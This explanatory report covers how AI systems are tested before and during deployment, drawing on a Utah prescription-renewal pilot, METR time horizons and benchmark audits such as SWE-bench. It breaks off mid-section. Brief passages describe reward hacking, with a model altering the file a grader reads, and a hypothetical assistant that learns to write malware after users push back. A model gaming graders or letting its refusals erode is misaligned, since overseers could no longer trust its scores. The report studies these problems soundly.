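# How AI systems are shown to be competent: testing before and during deployment

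## What does it mean to show that an AI system is competent?

Showing that an AI system is competent means gathering evidence that it does a particular job well enough for people to rely on it. Developers collect some of this evidence before release, from question sets and simulated tasks, and some afterwards, from real cases that people review. People working in medicine, road transport and general-purpose AI combine the two kinds of evidence differently. They have not settled how much of each is enough, or whether a system that does very well on tests still needs a period of supervised work.

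The disagreement tends to arise over a single decision, such as whether Utah officials should let a program from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The program looks up the patient's earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Doctors review its recommendations in the first phase of the trial, which was still running after seven months according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. What would the officials need to know before removing that review?

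### Capability, reliability and competence

The first question is whether the program can renew prescriptions at all. Capability is what a system can do at its best, under favourable conditions, and Doctronic had some evidence of it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the company told regulators its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But the company reviewed the cases itself, and urgent care differs from renewal. In urgent care, a patient arrives with a new complaint and the doctor chooses a treatment. In a renewal, the treatment already exists, and somebody has to notice whether anything has changed that makes it unsafe or useless. Utah's medical licensing board, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, describes a renewal as a reassessment that covers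 side effects, contraindications and new drug interactions. A program could be excellent at urgent care and still miss a slow decline in kidney function when renewing a prescription.

Reliability is how often a system succeeds over repeated and varied cases of the same task. It must be measured separately because a language model can answer the same question differently from one time to the next, and patients vary more than test questions do. Some misspell the names of their pills or forget one they bought over the counter. A success rate that sounds excellent may also look poor at scale, since a program that got 99% of prescription renewals right would get 100 wrong in every 10,000.

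Competence, the most demanding of these ideas, means doing a defined job to a stated standard, reliably, under the conditions in which the job is done. No one can judge whether a program is competent until the job, the standard and the conditions are specified. Regulators specify much of this by setting a scope of use, which is the tasks, people, places and conditions for which they approve a system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the program to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It rules out new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment plans. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company also excluded all injectable drugs for safety and hopes to add some later. Good results with tablets would be weak evidence that the program is competent with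 injectables, which have different doses and can go wrong in different ways.

The standard is harder to define than the scope. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring a nonhuman against an inflated picture of human competence, such as a doctor who never tires or forgets. Real doctors also disagree with each other, so agreement with one doctor is an unreliable measure. When a reviewing doctor in Utah wanted more information before a renewal, a second doctor usually thought the request unnecessary. A usable standard also has to weigh errors by the harm they do, because renewing a drug that then injures someone is far worse than sending a patient to a doctor who would have renewed it anyway. A single accuracy figure counts these errors equally.

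### Why a test result and an ability can come apart

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished performance from competence, but they use "competence" in a specialized sense. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to express that knowledge. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) instead defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. Both definitions are close to what engineers call capability. A hospital assessing whether a doctor is competent also needs to know how well the doctor will work in the conditions the hospital actually has.

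The distinction cuts both ways. A student may fail an examination out of nerves, and another may pass it by cheating.

Firestone uses infants as an example of failure despite ability. Babies drop their toys, but they seem to know something about gravity. When researchers show them a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do not expect objects to float. They drop toys because they lack motor control, so toy-dropping is a poor test of what they know about gravity.

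Machines run into similar obstacles. Image classifiers of the 2010s labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", an answer that no person would volunteer. But the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a list of the same kind, people agreed with the machine's choice more often than chance would predict. Language models offer closer parallels to present systems, and Millière and Rathkopf collect several:

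- Hu and Frank tested whether models track grammar. Asking a model which of two sentences is better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to each sentence. The question demanded an extra skill, passing judgement on grammar, that was not the one under test.
- Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models on deeply nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback while the models had received nothing. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.
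- Muennighoff and colleagues let a model generate more intermediate reasoning before it answered, and its scores on hard mathematics and science questions rose. The same model can fail a problem on a small budget and solve it on a large one.

Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fair: putting human limits on the machine, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Some failures remain even then, so not every failure can be excused. Researchers suspected that chimpanzees failed to learn spoken language only because of their vocal tracts, so they taught a chimpanzee sign language, but he still did not acquire its syntax. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a task that people find trivial. All nine stayed at or near chance, and neither limited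 eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain the failure. That result concerns the networks of its time, but newer ones can be tested the same way, by removing the obstacles one at a time and checking whether the failure remains.

A system that succeeds on a test without having the ability is the more worrying case for anyone about to give it real work. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that answers addition problems from a huge memorised table. It would answer every problem in the table correctly but fail on any other. They also caution against dismissing a model because it learned a general method of addition unlike the human one. Such a model could still add, since what matters is whether its method works on new cases.

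When examiners test a person, they can rely on what they already know about people. Someone who explains a drug interaction correctly can almost certainly also read a label and notice that a patient is confused. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* summarises the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that this inference from one performance to general competence fails for machines. He may overstate the problem for models that now handle many kinds of task, but an examination that samples medical knowledge thinly may still be enough for a doctor and not for a program.

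Whether a misleading failure or a misleading success matters more depends on who is using the test. A government laboratory that checks whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs to know what the model can do at its best, so a misleading failure is the dangerous result. A clinic worries more about a misleading success, and it has less reason to care why a system failed. If the program misses drug interactions only when it has too little time to reason, and the clinic will pay only for short reasoning, then the program is not competent for that clinic, even if it could be competent elsewhere.

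### The life of a model and the evidence it leaves

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the output. Developers save copies during training and run interim tests on them, mostly to learn for themselves whether the training is working. The results apply to a version that further training will soon replace.

When training ends, the developer freezes the model, meaning that its internal parameters no longer change. Testers then run release tests, which consist of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), simulated work, and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. These tests provide most of the evidence of capability, and some evidence of reliability if the testers repeat and vary the tasks enough. All testing up to this point, including interim tests, is pre-deployment testing.

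In careful programmes, restricted use comes next. A hospital may run a system in silent mode, on live cases but without letting its output affect them, or a developer may first release it to a small group of customers. Under supervised deployment, the system does real work and a person checks its decisions before or after they take effect. This stage provides the first evidence of competence in the full sense, because the patients, missing records and interruptions are now part of the actual job. General use then produces enough cases to expose rare failures. Monitoring through audits, complaints and incident reports shows whether the system still performs well after conditions change, for instance when a new drug reaches the market.

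Testing a model before deployment relies on freezing it, which means keeping its parameters fixed. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that findings stay valid until the next update because users receive the same model that evaluators tested. A chatbot can remember a user's name and still be frozen, because it looks the name up without changing its parameters. But the model is only part of the product. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, can change quickly, and a test of the old combination is then only indirect evidence about the new one.

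Test results would stop being reliable evidence about a model that kept learning from its users after deployment. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that passes a test of whether it refuses to write malware. Users push back when it refuses requests, many of them for honest reasons, and the assistant gradually learns that giving in makes people happy. Six months later, the test report no longer describes the model people are using. According to the essay, the leading models are still some way from learning like this.

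### Certifying a doctor and certifying a machine

Human professions gather evidence of competence over a whole career. *Integrating training, practice, and reflection within a new model* (Chan, Dowling and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works for doctors in Canada. A graduate takes a knowledge examination at the end of medical school, works for years as a resident under senior doctors, and passes an examination in a specialty. A provincial authority then grants a licence, which the doctor keeps by following a programme for maintaining competence. Until recently, doctors also took a separate examination of clinical skills.

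Some members of the medical profession criticise this path. Chan and colleagues point out that nearly all Canadian graduates pass the knowledge examination and that its results do not correlate with clinical performance in residency. They propose a graduated licence, like those for young drivers, with a transitional stage between close supervision and full independence. In CMAJ's *Is it time to replace high-stakes exams with graduated licensure?*, Brent Thoma, one of Chan's co-authors, argues that the best way to know whether people can practise medicine is to have them practise it and "keep a close eye on them". He admits that a resident's good results are hard to separate from the influence of the supervisor, who may have prompted at the right moment. He also thinks the existing system probably does a good job of keeping patients safe, so he argues for improving it.

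Regulators assess machines differently. An aviation authority examines an aircraft's design and approves the type, and the manufacturer can then build many aircraft to that design without proving it again each time. A safety case may support this kind of approval. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a prescription program, the top claim might be that its renewals injure no more patients than ordinary clinics' renewals do. Narrower claims would support it, namely that the program recognises the listed drug interactions, passes doubtful cases to a doctor, and cannot issue controlled drugs. Each would rest on its own test results or records, and a critic could challenge any one of these claims. Type approval suits software well in one respect, because copies of a frozen model are identical, unlike graduates of the same medical school.

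The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes each of the state's agreements with a company as a "controlled test". The department states elsewhere that signing one does not mean it endorses or approves the technology, so Utah's arrangement is neither a doctor's licence nor a type approval.

People disagree about which of the steps required of humans an AI system also needs. Few would object to examinations. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts AI prescribing in principle but wants standards akin to those for doctors, who train for years before they practise. Some proposals would go as far as licensing AI systems. By contrast, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has called the program "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but 500 urgent-care cases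 cannot support that claim.

Much of the disagreement is about what residency is for. It trains new doctors and lets experienced ones observe them. A frozen model learns nothing from its supervised cases unless the developer uses them to train a new version, so a residency would not be useful as training. But supervision also shows what happens with real patients, and for that purpose it may be as necessary for an AI system as for a new graduate.

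## How are models tested before release?

When a developer releases a model, nearly all the evidence about it comes from tests that involved no real patients or customers. Every test needs tasks and a way to grade the results, and most also need a measure of human performance for comparison. The simplest tests ask a model questions and check its answers against a key, while the most elaborate give it a computer, a folder of files and an assignment that would take a professional days.

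### Withheld questions and professional examinations

A model that has trained on much of the internet may have seen any question posted there, along with its answer. Test designers therefore write new questions, have other experts confirm the answers, and keep most of the set private. They can still publish the scores. Running a test can also expose its tasks, because an open-source model often runs on another company's servers, which receive every task the model attempts. METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, therefore runs its private tasks on such a model only through a provider that retains no data, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

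Even a secret question cannot show which model is better if every model answers it correctly or every model fails it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express a question's power to tell models apart as φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ peaks where difficulty equals capability. Esposito and Zhang recommend protected pools of questions that designers keep refilling, with the procedures open to inspection.

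That formula suits people who rank models. A clinic wants to know whether a program meets a standard, so it still has to include easy questions in its tests, because missing a well-known drug interaction could hurt a patient as badly as missing an obscure one.

Professional exams come with questions, a pass mark and a record of how people do. For years companies gave their models standardised exams and compared them with rival models on mathematics problems and legal questions, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Newer tests in law are more like the practical part of an exam. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, each assignment comes with a detailed brief, and the model must find the relevant facts across several documents and use them to produce work that meets every requirement. A material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score on the main measure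 to zero. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That ratio helps a law firm choose between the two models, but the firm would need the pass rate itself to decide whether to use either.

### Simulated users and environments

A prescription renewal is a conversation, so a list of questions reproduces it poorly. Testers can instead have a second language model play the patient. Its script might describe a 70-year-old woman who takes an over-the-counter painkiller and mentions it only if asked. The testers check whether the program under test asked about other medicines and whether it renewed the prescription or referred her to a doctor. If it failed, they can change one line of the script and run the conversation again to find out which detail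 mattered. The result depends on how realistically the second model plays the patient, and it may spell better and answer more patiently than most people renewing a prescription.

Some tests place a system in a simulated environment where it has to act. A current example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. People can solve all of the games. Grading is easy because the software records what the player achieved.

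### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 results also show how much the harness can affect a model's score. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which favours no developer, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can take into account at one time.

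Both figures are correct. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models on equal terms, while 99.9% is closer to GPT-6 Astra's capability. A buyer needs a score for the model in the harness they will use, which may differ from both.

METR tries to give each model a suitable harness without tuning the harness to the test. Its staff first run the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose among several harnesses and correct spurious failures. They then run the model with the chosen harness on a separate, larger test set. If they made these adjustments on the test set, some of the improvement might apply only to those tasks.

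Scores also depend on which tasks are counted. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step assignments, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points. IBTimes UK notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Claude Fable 5.2's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. Those nine may have been harder or easier than the rest, so part of the gap could come from excluding them.

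### Long tasks with tools, and how to grade them

Tests of long tasks let a model open files, write and run code, and correct its own mistakes before it submits a result. One example is AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark in which the firm Artificial Analysis gives a model reports and spreadsheets to work from. One question asks how much Medicaid in California spent on medical transport, and the model has to work out the total from the programme's own spending records. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts.

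Requiring five correct answers makes this a test of reliability, and it can make the score much lower than the average for a single attempt. If the model failed the remaining questions every time, that average would also be 62.5%. If it failed each of them only once in five attempts, the average would be 92.5%. The two patterns call for different precautions, because asking again would often expose an occasional error, since the answers would disagree, but might never expose an error the model makes every time.

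Graders must also decide how to score partly correct work. Agents' Last Exam has a measure that awards partial credit, which helps developers see progress on assignments that no model finishes. The legal test gives a zero for an invented citation, which is closer to how a court would treat it. Partial credit could be misleading for a prescription program, because nine correct checks do not make up for a tenth that missed a dangerous interaction.

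Automatic grading works when a computer can verify the result, for instance by running the code a model wrote. However, it is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the task. For example, the model can alter the file the grader reads. METR searches for such runs with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several people then review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. Even without reward hacking, automatic grading can rate work higher than a person would. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

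### Blind comparison with professionals' work

Much professional work, such as writing an investment memo, has no single correct answer to grade against. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, instead compares a model's work with a professional's. Experienced people in 44 occupations turned examples of their own work into assignments and supplied the finished product, often with the source files needed to produce it. The model receives the same request and files. Other professionals in the same occupation then judge which product is better, or whether they are about equally good, without knowing which one came from the model. The headline score is usually the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

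GDPval compares a model's work with a human's, so nobody has to set a pass mark. Graders are not told which work is the model's, which stops them from marking it down simply because a machine made it, although they may still recognize the model's style. The win rate, which is the share of comparisons the model wins, does not measure how much harm its errors would do. A single accuracy figure has the same limitation.

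OpenAI has since built an internal follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor while generating 22% fewer tokens, the units of text developers use to measure a model's output. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, gained 5.3 points over GPT-6.1 Sol. Both gains are relative to earlier models on OpenAI's own test, so they do not measure how often the models' work now matches a professional's.

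A comparison also doesn't show whether either product was good enough. The research organisation Epoch AI tested this by giving six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two models that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

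### How METR measures a time horizon

A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people to complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR has since enlarged the set of tasks.

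The method starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade. The original set ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (two hours if one person needs one hour and another needs four), which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

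Next, METR runs the model six times on each task, roughly 1,000 runs in all, and records the successes. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0% and 100%, to predict the chance of success from the length of the task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, the curve uses the logarithm of the length, so that going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. With p for the chance of success, t for the length of the task, H for the 50% horizon and b for the steepness of the curve, the formula is:

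ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(H / t)

The expression p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. When t equals H, the odds are even and p is 50%. Substituting another value of p and solving for t gives the horizon at that success rate.

For example, in May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes (186 minutes). Suppose the 50% horizon, H, is exactly 16 hours (960 minutes). An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so b is ln 4 / ln(960/186), or about 0.845. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, for which the same curve gives a task length of 960/230, or about 4 minutes.

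| Chance of success | Length of task | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 16 hours | METR |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | METR |
| 90% | about 71 minutes | extrapolation |
| 95% | about 29 minutes | extrapolation |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | extrapolation |

The last three rows are calculated from two published numbers, and METR has not measured them. The 50% horizon is uncertain because METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeated the caution when the Mythos result drew attention. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would drop below one minute. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would raise the 99% horizon to about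 10 minutes.

The extrapolation also depends on the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve. He found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, though difficulty rises steadily outside that range. The extrapolated 4 minutes falls within this 2-to-30-minute range. If a model does about as well on half-hour tasks as on two-minute ones, its 99% horizon could be almost anywhere between those lengths, or far outside them. The example therefore shows only that a model with a 50% horizon of many hours could have a 99% horizon of minutes.

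### What the time horizon can support

Critics have focused on the 50% success threshold. The AI critic Gary Marcus accepts that Mythos is very good at coding, but argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance", and points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort the measurement. If design mistakes made two in every hundred tasks impossible, a perfect model would score 98%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. METR may well be right about the pace, but this doesn't address Marcus's complaint about how reliable the models are now.

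The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, using an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on around a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Someone who could tell in advance which tasks the agent always completes could rely on it for those.

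The human times are also open to challenge. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR relies on a very small and biased sample drawn from its staff's peers. METR itself thinks its times overstate how long experts would take, because its contractors lack the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. The times could also be too short, because METR averages only successful attempts, and people who gave up might have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

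Statistical choices add to the spread of estimates, most of all for the strongest models, which fail few of the available tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, which raised its estimates for two unchanged models, GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%.

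The evidence that models' time horizons are growing exponentially is currently much better than the evidence for any one model's horizon in hours. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. METR's stronger contractors may have taken the harder tasks, which would affect the slope, but this is untested.

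METR published newer results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If this is accurate, the best models can finish tasks well beyond the 16-hour limit of the old set.

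Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgement, which developers find harder to train because no program can check the answer. A long horizon on checkable software tasks therefore gives a buyer only weak evidence about work where someone must decide what a good answer would be. It also doesn't show how long a medical task a model could handle, since METR has found that absolute horizons differ greatly between fields.

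### What tests before release do well

Despite these difficulties, tests before release provide evidence that real work cannot, and they provide it quickly. METR's 1,000 or so runs would take about a day if nothing broke. With repairs and human review, they take at least one to two weeks, still far less than doctors would need to supervise 1,000 cases of comparable length. Writing the tests is expensive, but running another model through an existing set costs comparatively little. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of a useful question rises ever more steeply as models improve, because fewer experts can write one that the best models fail.

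Testers can also repeat a case exactly. They can give two versions of a prescription program the same invented patient, with the same kidney function and the same forgotten painkiller, and any consistent difference in the results must come from the programs. They cannot do this with a real patient, who has only one first consultation. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI experiments are comparatively easy to reproduce because researchers can copy the code, data and models. Nguyen also notes that different implementations of the same learning algorithm often perform differently, which is another reason to publish the harness along with the score.

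Mistakes in a properly contained test harm nobody. If a model approves a dangerous prescription renewal for an invented patient, the developer learns of the fault and no real patient takes the drug. Developers need to take care with containment when a model has tools, because a model with internet access or real passwords can affect real systems during a test.

Finally, testers can choose rare cases on purpose. Suppose one renewal request in 10,000 comes from a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail and who has just started a second drug that makes the drug being renewed toxic. A clinic that handled 10,000 requests a year would see about one such patient a year, and a supervising doctor might miss the danger. Testers who have thought of it can write 200 test cases, varying the patient's age, wording and other medicines, and run every new version of the program through all of them before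 it reaches a clinic.

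## Why can a system pass the test and fail at the work?

Tests for rare dangers help a clinic only if they predict what will happen there, and often they do not. Researchers call the difference between test results and real-world performance the evaluation gap. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, the 2026 International AI Safety Report traces the gap to two sources. Models sometimes produce inflated results, and test environments can differ materially from the real world.

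Those explanations describe several problems with different remedies. If a prescription program did well on its tests and badly in a clinic, its developer would first have to find out whether the tests were wrong or had left out something the work in the clinic required.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used as a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem comes from a fault or request that somebody reported to one of 12 open-source projects and a programmer later resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. The change must then pass all of the hidden tests, which check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken.

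OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and keeping 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

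The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required a detail the description never mentioned. In one case the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a programmer who fixed the bug but gave the function a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. For example, one original fix had dealt with three bugs, and the tests checked all three even though the problem described only one.

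The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The auditors did not examine the 362 problems outside that group. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, but contamination, which means that the model met the test's questions or answers during training, makes it look better. The projects behind SWE-bench Verified and their fixes are public. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from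 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Google's model did so when given only the problem's identification number. The audit establishes that answers leaked, and OpenAI found signs that exposure helped, but it does not estimate how many points any model gained from memory.

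OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed.

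The best models had reached 80.3% on the same tasks, which is 587 passes. The engineers kept only 482 of the tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken, even if it solved all 482. Some of those passes were probably undeserved, because for about 69 tasks the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little and could accept an incomplete fix. The other 36 or more passes were on tasks with a different main fault, such as a requirement nobody had stated. Either the model guessed well, or it remembered something, or the engineers were too strict.

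A test for a prescription program could also produce scores that are too low or too high. Its answer key might count a safe renewal as an error, and its invented patients might closely resemble published case reports that the model had already read.

### A test narrower than the job

A test can have sound questions, a correct answer key and no leaked questions, and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do very well on it and still make mistakes with large numbers.

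Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences, to find out how often designers deal with this problem. A team of 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the test measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a reader can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or chance. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone could easily produce the difference between 81% and 83%.

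The reviewers' judgements were only moderately consistent. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also covers conference papers only up to 2024, so it leaves out newer company tests such as GDPval, which are based on real work.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether the tests measure the capabilities they are labelled with. Two tests that both measure reasoning should rank the models in a similar order, and a test of knowledge should rank them less similarly. But the rankings from tests of different capabilities often agreed as closely as those from tests of the same capability. A high score for "reasoning" may therefore show little more than that the model is good at tests in general.

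Safety benchmarks had a different problem, since tests with the same label often agreed only weakly with each other. Desai and colleagues note that the tests may all still be valid, because their designers may have had different but equally reasonable ideas of safety. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is harder to defend, because its accuracy score ranked the models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers publish with a commercial model.

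To find out how far a test falls short of the job, someone has to apply the job's own standard to work that has passed the test, because comparing tests with one another can't show this. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) applied that standard through programmers who maintain open-source projects and decide which changes to accept. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each one.

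Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%. This correction reduced the gap between the models' automatic scores and their acceptance rates from about 35 percentage points to about 24. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

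Some of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem, so the hidden tests missed outright errors as well as problems of style. METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The result is best read as a warning against assuming that a system that scores 60% will resolve 60% of real requests.

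METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about the reliability of the same benchmark's automatic tests. METR assumed that the tests rarely reject good work, and when its maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had been wrong. OpenAI found faults in most of the problems it audited. But METR's sample is small enough that the true share of problems with wrongful rejections could be almost 20%. OpenAI had also selected problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests, and a faulty test can still be right to reject a particular bad change. The gap METR found stayed about the same after it corrected for its own estimate of wrongful rejections.

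### The person who has to use the system

Most medical tests for AI models supply a complete, orderly description of a case, whereas patients have to produce that description themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference with 1,298 UK adults.

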